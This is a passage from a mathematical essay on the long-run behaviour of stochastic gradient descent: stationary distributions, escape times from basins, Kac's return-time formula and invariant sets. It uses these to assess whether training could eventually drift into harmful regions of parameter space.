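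Later writers often state the result without these conditions. The online essay *My impression of singular learning theory* calls it a basic fact that SGD's stationary distribution depends exponentially on the loss. It concludes that, at equal loss, SGD finds each function in proportion to the number of parameter settings that produce it. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes SGD as "formally a Gibbs sampler", though it states that convergence requires noise in every direction. By contrast, *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Corlouer and colleagues also say that it does not apply directly to SGD, because the noise is uneven and the minima of neural networks are highly degenerate.

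There is one kind of network for which the infinite volume of parameter space does not arise. In a scale-invariant network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the output unchanged, so one can keep the weights on a sphere, whose area is finite. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about the noise, SGD on this sphere settles into the distribution that minimizes

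$$F = U - TS$$

where $U$ is the average loss and $S$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the distribution spreads. The minimizer is again the Gibbs distribution, so fixing the infinite volume does not remove the need for assumptions about the noise.

### When noise varies with direction and position

Consider a bowl with curvature 1 in one direction and 100 in another. Langevin noise spreads the weights ten times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one, so the cloud of visited points has the same shape as the bowl. Now suppose that the noise is stronger in steep directions, with covariance $C = \kappa H$. The equation of Mandt and colleagues then gives

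$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta\kappa}{2B}\,I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The cloud is round, whatever the shape of the bowl. SGD does not use the extra room in the flat direction, so the time it spends in different parts of the bowl is no longer proportional to their volume, even at equal loss.

Minibatch noise often behaves this way. The online post *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows that the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature near a minimum, at least for models whose output is linear in the input. The post also cites analyses suggesting that training with such noise finds flat minima exponentially faster than training with Langevin noise. Training can therefore favor wide basins more strongly while no longer visiting regions in proportion to their volume.

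Noise that varies from place to place has a different effect. With one weight and a temperature $T(w)$ that depends on position, the stationary density is

$$p(w) \propto \frac{1}{T(w)} \exp\left(-\int^{w} \frac{L'(u)}{T(u)}\,du\right)$$

On a flat stretch of the loss, the exponential is constant and the density is proportional to $1/T(w)$. If the temperature on the left half is a quarter of that on the right half, the process spends 80 percent of its time on the left, even though the two halves have equal length and equal loss.

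A barrier makes the difference much larger. Suppose two basins have the same depth and shape and are separated by a ridge 0.01 above their lowest points. If the temperature is 0.0005 on one side of the ridge and 0.001 on the other, the process spends about 31,000 times as long in the basin with the lower temperature. This exceeds the factor of 21,000 in the earlier example, even though the volumes here are equal.

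### A stationary distribution with almost no volume

The strongest mathematical evidence against the Bayesian reading comes from *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025). It presents networks for which SGD's long-run distribution occupies no volume.

The two-weight network shows how this happens. With one example per batch, every gradient lies along the direction $(w_2, w_1)$. A step therefore has the form

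$$w_1' = w_1 - a w_2, \qquad w_2' = w_2 - a w_1$$

where $a$ depends on the step size and the example. Squaring both and subtracting gives

$$w_1'^2 - w_2'^2 = (1 - a^2)\,(w_1^2 - w_2^2)$$

On the valley floor, with a step size of 0.1, $a$ is either 0.04 or $-0.04$. Each step then removes 0.16 percent of the difference between the squares, so the difference halves in about 430 steps. The noise only pushes the network up the valley's sides, but because the valley is curved, the slope brings the network back down slightly nearer the middle.

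In the long run, the two weights have equal size, so the stationary distribution lies on the two diagonals of the plane. The diagonals have zero area, while the Gibbs density is positive everywhere, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite at any temperature.

Ziyin and colleagues trained this kind of network in three ways. Gradient descent without noise kept the difference between the squares constant. Langevin noise made the network drift further and further along the floor, and SGD brought the difference to zero.

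They proved a general version of this result, the law of balance, for any two groups of weights that have the same rescaling symmetry as the weights into and out of a ReLU unit. Matching sets of weights in a transformer's attention layers often have this symmetry too. Under this law, SGD moves towards a point where the gradient noise in the two groups is equal.

For a network that adds up several products of weights, they also found the whole stationary distribution. Raising the temperature of Langevin dynamics spreads the weights more widely, but in this network, more noise can make them spread less. With one hidden layer, if the ratio of step size to batch size exceeds

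$$\frac{\eta}{B} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathrm{Var}[xy]}$$

all the weights shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and targets equal to the input plus noise of variance 1, this happens at $1/3$. The reason is that near zero, the noise is proportional to the weights themselves. It multiplies them by random factors, and strong noise makes the long-run product of these factors shrink. The distribution is not unique either, because a network that starts with all its weights at zero never leaves.

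It is less clear how far this carries over to larger networks. Ziyin and colleagues say that their theory is limited to a minimal model. In a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, the sizes of the two layers became only approximately equal. Each unit had 20 incoming and 20 outgoing weights, so rescaling accounts for one of about 40 directions for each unit, and volume could still matter in the others. Still, the result shows that training can spend no time in a region of parameter space that has a large volume and low loss.

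### Step size and energy

Mandt and colleagues describe SGD within a single basin. Azizian and colleagues study how SGD divides its time among many basins, without assuming continuous motion or Langevin noise. They work out how hard it is to move from each basin to each of the others.

For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a path $\gamma(t)$ through parameter space has the cost

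$$\int \frac{|\dot\gamma(t) + \nabla L(\gamma(t))|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,dt$$

A path $\gamma$ that follows the gradient downhill has zero action, because then $\dot\gamma = -\nabla L$. The lowest-action way to climb is to retrace the downhill path, which has action $2\Delta L/\sigma^2$ for a rise of $\Delta L$. SGD makes a given move between basins with probability roughly $e^{-S/\eta}$, where $S$ is the lowest action of any path that makes the move.

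The energy $E_i$ of basin $i$ is the lowest total cost of a set of moves that connects every other basin to it. In the long run, the share of time that SGD spends near the bottom of basin $i$ is

$$\mu_\infty(i) \propto e^{-E_i/\eta}$$

up to an error in the energy that can be made as small as one likes by taking a small enough step size $\eta$.

For instance, suppose that basin A has a loss of 0 and basin B a loss of 0.1, that the pass between them has a loss of 0.3, and that $\sigma^2 = 1$. Moving from B to A means climbing 0.2, so A has an energy of 0.4. Moving from A to B means climbing 0.3, so B has an energy of 0.6. With a step size of 0.01, SGD spends about $e^{20}$, or 500 million, times as long in A. The height of the pass affects both energies equally and cancels out. In general, Gaussian noise of this kind gives $E_i = 2L_i/\sigma^2$ plus a constant, which is the Gibbs formula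 with $T = \eta\sigma^2/2$. (Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a whole batch, so the batch size does not appear separately.)

With other kinds of noise, the basin with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss. Azizian and colleagues consider noise whose variance grows with the loss and is larger in steep directions, as earlier experiments found in neural networks. They derive a bound in which the energies of all other basins rise as a given basin gets flatter, but depend only logarithmically on that basin's depth. Flatness matters more than depth here because of how the noise behaves, not because a flat basin has more volume.

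The formula does not include volume. The two basins in 1,000 dimensions differ in volume by a factor of 21,000, or $e^{9.95}$. This has the same effect as an energy difference of about 0.1 at a step size of 0.01, or about 0.001 at a step size of 0.0001. Azizian and colleagues keep the number of weights fixed while the step size shrinks, so any difference in volume eventually becomes negligible next to a difference in energy. If two basins have equal energy, the theorem does not determine which one training spends more time in.

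This limit is a poor fit for networks with millions or billions of weights. With 30 million weights, a basin that is 1 percent wider in every direction has about $e^{298{,}500}$ times the volume. The step size would have to be below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ for this difference in volume to matter less than an energy difference of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues used a step size of about $10^{-3}$, but with a variant of Adam, so the two step sizes are not directly comparable.

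It is fairer to compare the two terms in units of loss. Under Langevin noise, the 1 percent advantage in width is worth about $0.01\,nT$, and the formula for the temperature gives

$$nT = \frac{\eta}{2B} \cdot n\sigma^2$$

where $n\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single example's gradient, added up over all the weights. If this sum stays about the same as networks grow, so does the value of extra width. Suppose that removing the noise at the end of training would lower the loss by 0.05. In a bowl, this excess is $nT/2$, so $nT$ is 0.1 and the extra width is worth 0.001 in loss. Whether volume matters therefore depends on whether the basins differ in loss by more than this, and a small step size alone does not settle it.

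The theorem also assumes some noise in every direction at every point, but the noise from $N$ training examples covers at most $N-1$ directions. The assumption therefore fails for any network with more weights than examples, and for the two-weight network with its two examples. A further obstacle is that the theorem only describes runs that have gone on long enough, however small the step size. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that letting time go to infinity before the noise goes to zero can give a different answer from taking the limits in the opposite order. The paper's Bayesian theory agreed with networks trained by Adam only because the procedure filtered out runs stuck at poor minima.

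### Why SGD lingers at degenerate points

One commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory* accepted that broad basins would attract SGD but saw no mechanism that would draw it to the points where several flat valleys meet. These points have the lowest local learning coefficient $\lambda$, so the volume around them shrinks most slowly as the tolerance tightens. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes such a mechanism for Langevin noise.

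The loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, for example, is zero on both axes of the plane. Away from the origin, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ on the vertical axis and $1/4$ on the horizontal one. A network on the vertical axis sits in a valley that widens towards the origin. Noise keeps pushing it up the valley's sides, where the loss also slopes down towards the origin. The preference for volume therefore acts as a force along the valley floor. At low temperature, this force is proportional to $1/|w_2|$, so it grows without limit as the network nears the origin. Once there, the network moves onto the horizontal axis and stays on it.

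Larsson derives this limiting motion but does not prove that Langevin dynamics converges to it, and says the method does not immediately extend to more general noise. This limitation is important because the random perturbations that produce the pull can disappear when the noise comes from minibatches.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* attributes this to how the noise arises. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $f(\theta)$ and the best possible value of $f$ is zero. The noise at $\theta$ is then proportional to the gradient of $f$. If $f = w_1 w_2$, the gradient on the line $w_1 = 0$ is $(w_2, 0)$, so the noise pushes the network off the line, and the slope of the loss can then carry it towards the origin. If $f = w_1^2 w_2$, the gradient on the same line is zero, so there is no noise to push the network off it.

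The post's simulations show both kinds of behaviour. In one two-weight landscape, SGD zigzagged along a valley to its most degenerate point, as the Bayesian posterior predicts. In another, where the valley floor had no curvature in any direction, the runs stopped at different places along it. Their distance from the most degenerate point stayed constant while the posterior grew more concentrated there. In one-weight landscapes with two basins, almost every run left a sharp basin for a degenerate one, but none crossed between two degenerate basins.

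These landscapes are far simpler than those of real networks, as the post acknowledges. But they show that SGD can stay in a flat region for a long time, whatever the region's share of the volume, because the noise there is weak and the network moves slowly. The same thing happens in the flat stretch with two temperatures.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to correct the Bayesian picture for this slow movement. In ordinary diffusion, the distance from the start grows as the square root of time, so 100 times as many steps lead ten times as far. In their theory, the distance $R$ after time $t$ grows more slowly late in training:

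$$R(t) \sim t^{\,d_s/2\lambda}$$

Here $d_s$ is the spectral dimension, which describes how quickly the volume that SGD has visited grows. It can't exceed $\lambda$, so the exponent is at most one half. The measured exponent was 0.33 for a language model with about a million weights, so 100 times as many steps take SGD only about 4.6 times as far. For the image network ResNet-18, the exponent was 0.004, and the same increase in steps adds only about 2 percent to the distance.

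They then replace the temperature in the Gibbs formula with a quantity that depends on how easily SGD moves through the region:

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/D}, \qquad D = \xi^{\,2 - 2\lambda/d_s}$$

The theory averages out small details of the landscape over a length scale $\xi$. SGD's distribution is then a tempered posterior, meaning the Bayesian posterior with its probabilities raised to a power. Here the power depends on how accessible each region is.

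To test this, they trained many copies of one small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. They grouped the trained networks into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD runs with its share of the posterior, which they estimated by Langevin sampling. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD runs than of the posterior. After the correction for accessibility, the two sets of shares almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

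The agreement is close, but it covers a single small task, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose $\xi$ by checking which values made their theory fit the SGD runs best. For larger language and image models, they measured only how far the weights move, and they calculated $d_s$ from that same movement. Those results support the claim that late training is slow, but involve no comparison between SGD and a posterior. The theory also assumes large batches and an approximate steady state, and does not fully cover Adam. Even in the small test, the uncorrected shares of SGD runs did not match the posterior.

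## How long training takes to reach a rare configuration

A stationary distribution describes training in the limit of many steps. According to one argument about harmful networks, which relies on the same limit, training is random and so will enter every region of parameter space, including harmful ones, given enough steps. If this were right, training would take longer to reach a small region but would still reach it.

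A training run visits at most one configuration per step. With 32 bits for each weight, Pythia 31M has about $10^{290{,}000{,}000}$ possible configurations, so a run of a million steps misses almost all of them. But a harmful region may contain an enormous number of configurations, and a run only has to reach one of them to enter the region.

### What ergodicity guarantees

The argument requires training to be irreducible, meaning that from any starting point it has some chance of eventually reaching every region of non-zero volume. It often also relies on ergodicity, meaning that wherever training starts, it spends the same long-run share of its steps in a region $R$. This share is the region's stationary probability $\pi(R)$. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) gives the usual test for ergodicity, which is that any region the process can never enter or leave must have probability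 0 or 1.

If $\pi(R)$ is above zero, an ergodic process must visit $R$ and keep coming back, since otherwise its share of time there would shrink to nothing. The definition gives no date for the first visit. That date is the hitting time,

$$\tau_R = \min\{k : \theta_k \in R\}$$

The mixing time is the number of steps until the probability of being in each configuration barely depends on where the process started. A short mixing time does not imply a short hitting time. A process that picks one of $10^{100}$ configurations at random at every step mixes in a single step, but it needs $10^{100}$ steps on average to find any particular configuration. By contrast, gradient descent in the bowl with 100 weights reaches a region with a volume of $10^{-600}$ in 132 steps, because the slope leads there.

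Ordinary SGD may not be ergodic. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo study it as a continuous process with no noise in many directions in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025). They prove that at least one stationary distribution exists if the loss rises steeply enough far from the origin. But they prove convergence to a single one only in simple cases, such as a quadratic loss with constant noise, or after adding Gaussian noise to every step.

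### Kac's formula

For an ergodic process, a formula that Mark Kac proved in 1947 links the stationary probability of a region to the average time between visits:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return time to } R] = \frac{1}{\pi(R)}$$

*Exact encounter times for many random walkers on regular and complex networks* (2009) derives the mean return time to $R$ informally. If we write a 1 for each step inside $R$ and a 0 for each step outside, a long record of $k$ steps contains about $k\pi(R)$ ones and $k(1-\pi(R))$ zeros. There are therefore $(1-\pi(R))/\pi(R)$ zeros for each one on average. Adding 1 for the step that returns to $R$ gives a mean return time of $1/\pi(R)$.

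*Lecture 23*, a set of course notes, states the formula for single states of any irreducible process with countably many states and a stationary distribution. *Boost your favorite Markov Chain Monte Carlo sampler using Kac's theorem* (2022) gives a version for continuous spaces. This version covers SGD with a fixed step size if SGD has a stationary distribution and can reach the region.

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* illustrates the formula with compressed air. If a bottle holding one mole of air is opened in a closed room, all the air will in principle eventually return to the bottle. The stationary probability of that state is the ratio of the bottle's volume to the room's, raised to the power of the number of molecules. For a one-litre bottle in a room of 30,000 litres, this probability is about one in $10^{2.7 \times 10^{24}}$.

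If a harmful region has a stationary probability of $10^{-100}$, the average return time is $10^{100}$ steps. A run of a million steps that begins in the stationary distribution has a $10^{-100}$ chance of being in the region at any one step, so its chance of entering the region during the run is at most $10^{-94}$. For a billion such runs, the chance that any of them enters the region is at most $10^{-85}$.

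Even a simple region can have a probability this small. Suppose that 100 weights move randomly over a flat loss landscape inside a ball, so that equal volumes are equally likely. A smaller ball inside it with one tenth of the radius then has a stationary probability of exactly $10^{-100}$. With 1,000 weights, the probability is $10^{-1000}$.

Kac's formula gives the average time to return to the region for a process that starts inside it, which can be much shorter than the wait for a process that starts outside. If each visit lasts 1,000 steps on average, almost all returns take one step, and the gaps between visits last about $10^{103}$ steps.

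A more serious limitation is that training does not begin in the stationary distribution. For example, a single weight in the bowl $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, under Langevin noise with a temperature of 0.0001, has a long-run standard deviation of 0.01. The stationary probability that it lies more than 0.5 from zero is therefore about $10^{-545}$. A run that starts at 0.6 begins in that region, leaves after a few steps, and in practice never returns. Training can likewise pass through a harmful region of tiny stationary probability on its way down, but this happens early, because of the slope, and training for longer does not make it more likely.

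### The time to cross a barrier

How long a run takes from a given start depends on the barriers in its way. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, calculate the mean number of steps that SGD needs to come close to the lowest point of the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx e^{E/\eta}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the energy $E$ depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. For any small tolerance $\varepsilon$, they prove that the mean lies between $e^{(E-\varepsilon)/\eta}$ and $e^{(E+\varepsilon)/\eta}$ when $\eta$ is small enough. Their proofs also hold when the target is a different group of minima, so the estimate can apply to a harmful minimum.

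They illustrate the result with a two-weight landscape, a version of a standard test function called the three-hump camel. It has three basins in a row. SGD starts in the middle one, the lowest point is in the left one, and the right one is a trap that is deeper than the middle basin. To see why the trap matters, take round heights for the landscape:

| Place | Loss |
|---|---|
| Bottom of the middle basin, where SGD starts | 0 |
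| Bottom of the trap | −3 |
| Pass between the middle basin and the trap | 1 |
| Pass between the middle basin and the goal | 2 |

With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a climb of height $h$ takes about $e^{ch}$ steps, where $c = 2/(\sigma^2\eta)$. The direct route to the goal requires a climb of 2, but the pass to the trap is lower, so SGD usually falls into the trap first. Getting back to the middle basin requires a climb of 4, which takes about $e^{4c}$ steps. From there, SGD is about $e^{c}$ times as likely to fall back into the trap as to reach the goal, so it needs about $e^{c}$ attempts. The total is about $e^{5c}$ steps, where 5 is the height from the bottom of the trap to the pass that leads to the goal. The mean time to reach the goal therefore depends on whichever trap adds the most steps, among those a run is likely to fall into, even if an easier route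 exists.

Azizian and colleagues tested this by running SGD 500 times at each of several step sizes $\eta$. They used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 and counted the steps until SGD came within 0.01 of the lowest point. The formula predicts that the logarithm of the mean number of steps increases linearly with $1/\eta$. A line fitted freely to the data had an $R^2$ of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit), and a line with the predicted slope had an $R^2$ of 0.97.

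The distribution of step counts had two peaks, roughly corresponding to runs that went straight to the goal and runs that fell into the trap first. Some runs can therefore arrive early even when the mean time is long.

Because of the exponential, the mean time depends very strongly on the step size. If $E = 0.1$, the mean time at a step size of 0.01 is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 steps, and a run of a million steps will almost certainly reach the configuration. At a step size of 0.001, the mean is $e^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{43}$ steps. A machine taking $10^{18}$ steps per second would need more than 60 million times the age of the universe.

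One can also turn the formula around. In $k$ steps, SGD can be expected to overcome energies up to about

$$E \approx \eta \ln k$$

At a step size of 0.01, this limit is about 0.14 for a million steps and 0.21 for a billion, so training a thousand times longer raises it by only 50%.

If the landscape has no spurious minima (local minima with a higher loss than the global one), $E$ is zero and the time is no longer exponential. Azizian and colleagues cite proofs that some networks have no spurious minima if one hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples. They also cite findings that hidden layers with about the square root of that number of units, or about 245 for 60,000 images, can make the spurious minima arbitrarily shallow.

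These results help explain why training reaches a low loss so easily. But they are about reaching any network that fits the data, and both safe and harmful networks can do that. We therefore can't infer from them how long a run would take to get from a safe low-loss network to a harmful one.

The formula also assumes noise in every direction. Barbieri and colleagues drop this assumption and describe two phases of training. The slope first pulls the weights towards the nearest minimum, and the noise can later drive them out. The paper's upper limit on the mean exit time requires noise in only one direction, so the weights can escape a basin even when most directions have no noise. But the paper's lower and upper limits can be very far apart. For a one-weight bowl with curvature 1 and radius 1, a step size of 0.01, batches of 100 and noise variance 1, the lower limit is 10,000 units of time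 and the upper limit is about $10^{4343}$, where each unit is 100 steps.

### Guarantees for Langevin training

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) has a stronger long-run guarantee than plain SGD because it adds Langevin noise to each step. This noise is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size, while minibatch noise moves the weights by an amount proportional to $\eta$. Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, point out that for small step sizes the minibatch noise is too weak to give SGD the same guarantee.

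Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, give a number of steps after which SGLD is close to the Gibbs distribution. Up to constants, it is

$$k \approx \frac{\beta(n+\beta)}{\lambda_*\,\varepsilon^4}\,\ln^5\!\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

where $n$ is the number of weights, $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature and $\varepsilon$ sets the accuracy. The spectral gap $\lambda_*$ is the rate at which the continuous version of the process forgets its start.

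The gap can be exponentially small, so the number of steps can be exponentially large even though the rest of the formula contains only powers of $n$ and $\beta$. With the general estimate of the gap that Raginsky and colleagues prove, the number of steps grows roughly as $e^n$, which has about 13 million digits for Pythia 31M. They call their estimate very conservative, so the true time may be far shorter. They also show that replacing the loss with a suitably smoothed version removes the dependence on $n$. But they note that an exponential dependence on $\beta$ is unavoidable when there are several local minima.

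Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at hitting times instead of mixing times. They choose a target set $U$ and consider every region $A$ outside it. For each one, they compare the Gibbs probability at its surface, where the process can leave, with the probability inside. The smallest ratio is the restricted Cheeger constant $C$. A small $C$ means that the process could get stuck somewhere before it reaches the target. The number of steps needed is at most

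$$k_{\max} \le \frac{M}{\min\{1, C\}^4}$$

where $M$ grows only as a power of the number of weights and the other settings.

For any target of non-zero volume, $C$ is above zero, so SGLD with a small enough step size will eventually reach the target. This is a rigorous version of the original argument. But the upper bound on the time depends on the target. If the target is the set of all approximate local minima, $C$ is not small, and SGLD reaches it in polynomial time even if mixing takes exponentially long. For a particular basin behind a high pass, $C$ can be tiny. The time to leave a basin of depth $h$ at temperature $T$ grows at least exponentially with $h/T$. For a depth of 0.3 and a temperature of 0.01, the exponential factor is about $e^{30}$, or $10^{13}$, if the constant in the exponent is 1. Bumps about $T$ high hardly slow SGLD down.

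Chen, Du and Tong (2019) tighten these limits in *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Under suitable conditions, the time SGLD takes to reach a first-order stationary point, where the slope is almost zero, does not depend on the number of weights. These points include every saddle and every minimum, safe or harmful.

The guarantees of short training times are therefore for targets that training can find almost anywhere, and none of them covers reaching a particular rare region. Zhang and colleagues add that their analysis does not apply to models whose training loss can fall far below their loss on new data, as often happens with interpolating networks.

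### Heavy-tailed noise and low barriers

Heavy-tailed noise in real training could make these times much shorter. Gaussian noise almost never produces a large jump, so SGD has to cross a barrier through many small steps that happen to go uphill. Heavy-tailed noise produces large values far more often and can carry the weights across in one jump. Azizian and colleagues assume light tails in their theorem, but they cite several studies which find that, under general conditions, the long-run distribution of SGD's weights is heavy-tailed.

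Reducing the step size can slow escape far less under heavy-tailed noise than under light-tailed noise. Suppose that the noise exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$ and that the edge of the basin is a distance of 1 away. At a step size of 0.01, a jump to the edge requires noise of 100, which occurs about once in a million steps. At a step size of 0.001, it requires noise of 1,000, which occurs about once in a billion steps, so reducing the step size tenfold makes escape 1,000 times slower. With light-tailed noise and $E = 0.1$, the same reduction makes escape $10^{39}$ times slower.

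With a finite training set, however, the noise at any setting of the weights has a largest possible value, so the power law can't hold for arbitrarily large noise. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient, limits the jumps further. Large jumps make it easier to leave a basin but do little to help find a small region. In the flat ball with 100 weights, a jump to a random point lands in the smaller ball with probability $10^{-100}$, however heavy the tails of the noise are.

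Barriers may also be low. *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2024) discusses 2018 experiments by Draxler and colleagues, which suggest that the minima found in realistic training belong to one connected and fairly flat region. If the barrier energy $E$ is only 0.001 and the step size $\eta$ is also 0.001, the factor $e^{E/\eta}$ is about 2.7, so barriers would do little to slow training.

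The network still has to cross the flat region, and measurements by Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that it moves very slowly late in training. Low barriers also don't solve the problem of finding a small target, which arises even in the flat ball, where there are no barriers. Li and colleagues note that the region in Draxler's experiments is often not completely flat and may contain several separate basins.

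### Equilibrium inside one basin

Mixing can be fast within a basin even when it is extremely slow between basins. Li and colleagues prove this for networks whose normalization layers make them scale-invariant. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. From almost any start, the distribution of the weights settles down after about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, up to slowly growing factors. It then stays nearly the same until at least

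$$k \approx e^{c/\sqrt{\eta\lambda}}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. If $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.01, the settling takes on the order of 10,000 steps. If $c$ were 1, the equilibrium would last for about $10^{43}$ steps.

Li and colleagues describe this equilibrium as "both local in space and temporary in time". It depends on which basin the run started in, but not on where in that basin it started. Training reaches its eventual distribution over all the basins only after an exponentially long time, far longer than any real run. The proof treats SGD as continuous motion and assumes that the noise can move the network in every direction along the valley floor. In the two-weight network, the noise has no component along the valley floor.

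If training behaves like this, Kac's formula applies within the basin, with the local equilibrium in place of the full stationary distribution. A million-step run would spend about 1,000 steps in a harmful region that has a probability of one thousandth under the local equilibrium. Training would still not reach a region whose local probability is $10^{-100}$.

Whether a run ends in a harmful basin elsewhere in parameter space depends far more on where it starts than on how long it lasts. If 1 percent of random initializations lie in a harmful basin, about 1 percent of runs end there, and making each run ten times longer hardly changes that share.

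### Falling learning rates

Training runs have a limited number of steps, and developers usually lower the learning rate during training, often almost to zero. Training then has no single stationary distribution, because the rule for updating the weights keeps changing.

Suppose that $E = 0.1$ and that the chance of an escape at each step is $e^{-E/\eta}$. At a constant learning rate of $\eta = 0.01$, a run of a million steps has about 45 escapes on average. If the rate instead falls linearly from 0.01 to zero over the run, the average drops to about 4, and nearly three quarters of these escapes come in the first tenth of the run. The chance of any escape in the second half is about one in 21,000, so the run almost always stays in whichever basin it occupies at the halfway point.

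With a falling learning rate, even endless training may not reach every region. Early work on SGD, which Azizian and colleagues review, studied step sizes that shrink to zero while their sum stays infinite and the sum of their squares stays finite. An example is $\eta_k = 0.01/k$. Under standard conditions, SGD then converges to a local minimum and stays there. For the same $E$, the expected number of escapes over infinitely many steps is

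$$e^{-10} + e^{-20} + e^{-30} + \dots \approx 0.000045$$

For escapes to continue forever, the learning rate after $k$ steps must fall no faster than about $E/\ln k$. With $E = 0.1$, that is 0.0072 after a million steps and 0.0036 after a trillion. Raginsky and colleagues note that much of the early theory of Langevin training concerned annealing, in which both the step size and the temperature fall. A schedule that brings the learning rate close to zero within a million steps lowers it much too fast to guarantee that escapes continue.

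### The form of the argument that survives

With unlimited time, a constant step size and noise that can reach every region, training will eventually enter any harmful region of non-zero volume. Only a much weaker claim holds for real runs. Once a run has settled in a basin, it can enter a harmful region in that basin by chance if the region's local share is not much smaller than one divided by the number of remaining steps. With a million steps left, that is a share of around one in a million. The run can also cross into another basin by chance if the energy needed is no more than about $\eta \ln k$, but it must then still reach the harmful region within that basin.

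Longer training raises the chance that a run visits a harmful region at some point, which is different from the chance that the final network is harmful. If a region's local share is one in a million, a run at a constant learning rate spends on average about one step there in a million steps, and about 1,000 in a billion. In both cases, the chance that the final weights lie in the region is one in a million.

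## Regions that training cannot leave

For some regions of parameter space, even unlimited time is not enough, because minibatch noise can never carry a run into them.

A network slightly larger than the two-weight one shows this exactly. Let $f(x) = (u_1 w_1 + u_2 w_2)\,x$. On any batch, the gradient for $u_i$ is $g w_i$ and the gradient for $w_i$ is $g u_i$, where the number $g$ depends on the batch but is the same for both hidden units. One step of SGD therefore gives

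$$u_i' + w_i' = (1 - \eta g)(u_i + w_i)$$

Each step multiplies both sums by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. If $u_1 + w_1$ starts at three times $u_2 + w_2$, the run will never enter the region where this ratio lies between $-2$ and $2$. That region includes networks with the lowest possible loss, and it fills about 70 percent of parameter space when all the initial weights come from the same normal distribution and volume is measured by that distribution.

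In *Law of Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023) found a fixed ratio of this kind and wrote of a "loss of ergodicity", meaning that SGD does not visit all solutions with equal training loss equally often. Ergodicity also fails here in the stricter sense, because the long-run result depends on where training starts.

### Units that stay off or stay identical

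A hidden unit's incoming weights receive a gradient only if its outgoing weights are non-zero, and its outgoing weights receive one only if its output is non-zero. If all of these weights are zero and the activation function maps zero to zero, as most modern ones do, no training example can change them. Similarly, two units in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical.

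In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) call a set of weights invariant if a training run that starts in it stays there, whatever the learning rate, batch size or order of the data. A network with two hidden layers of 40 units each has 80 invariant sets in which one unit is off and 1,560 in which two units are identical. Each set has zero volume, so a random start almost never lies in one, but SGD may still be drawn towards it.

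The noise shrinks as a run approaches an invariant set. For a single weight $\theta$ with an invariant set at zero, SGD in its continuous approximation is attracted to zero if

$$L''(0) + \tfrac{1}{2} D''(0) > 0$$

where $L''(0)$ is the curvature of the average loss and $D(\theta)$ is the strength of the noise, which is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. At a peak of the loss, $L''(0)$ is negative, but strong enough noise outweighs it. For example, $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4}(\theta^2 - 1.5)^2$ has a peak at zero between two minima. If the noise is $\zeta\theta$ and $\zeta$ is above about 1.73, the stationary distribution is concentrated entirely on the peak.

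Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in real networks by training two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, for up to a million steps. They treated units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10 percent. Many layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units, and higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels.

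The collapse also seemed to improve final accuracy. In runs that began with a learning rate of 0.1, loss and accuracy levelled off by 10,000 steps, but keeping the high rate for 40,000 steps before lowering it still led to fewer independent units and better final accuracy.

These runs also used weight decay, which *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) treats as a separate cause of collapse. A higher learning rate strengthens both causes, so the learning-rate results cannot distinguish between them. A test with label noise gives clearer evidence. With learning rate and weight decay fixed, giving more images a random wrong label left fewer independent units. Changing the batch size had irregular effects, which the simple theory does not predict. Units that differ by almost 10 percent are only near an invariant set, so they can still separate.

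### Growth on average, collapse in a typical run

Noise can hold a network at a maximum of the loss when it multiplies the weights by random factors. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and two equally common examples, with losses $-5w^2$ and $4.5w^2$. The average loss, $-0.25w^2$, is highest at zero, so gradient descent on all the data moves the weight away from zero. With a step size of 0.1 and one example per batch, SGD multiplies the weight by either 2 or 0.1 at each step, with equal probability.

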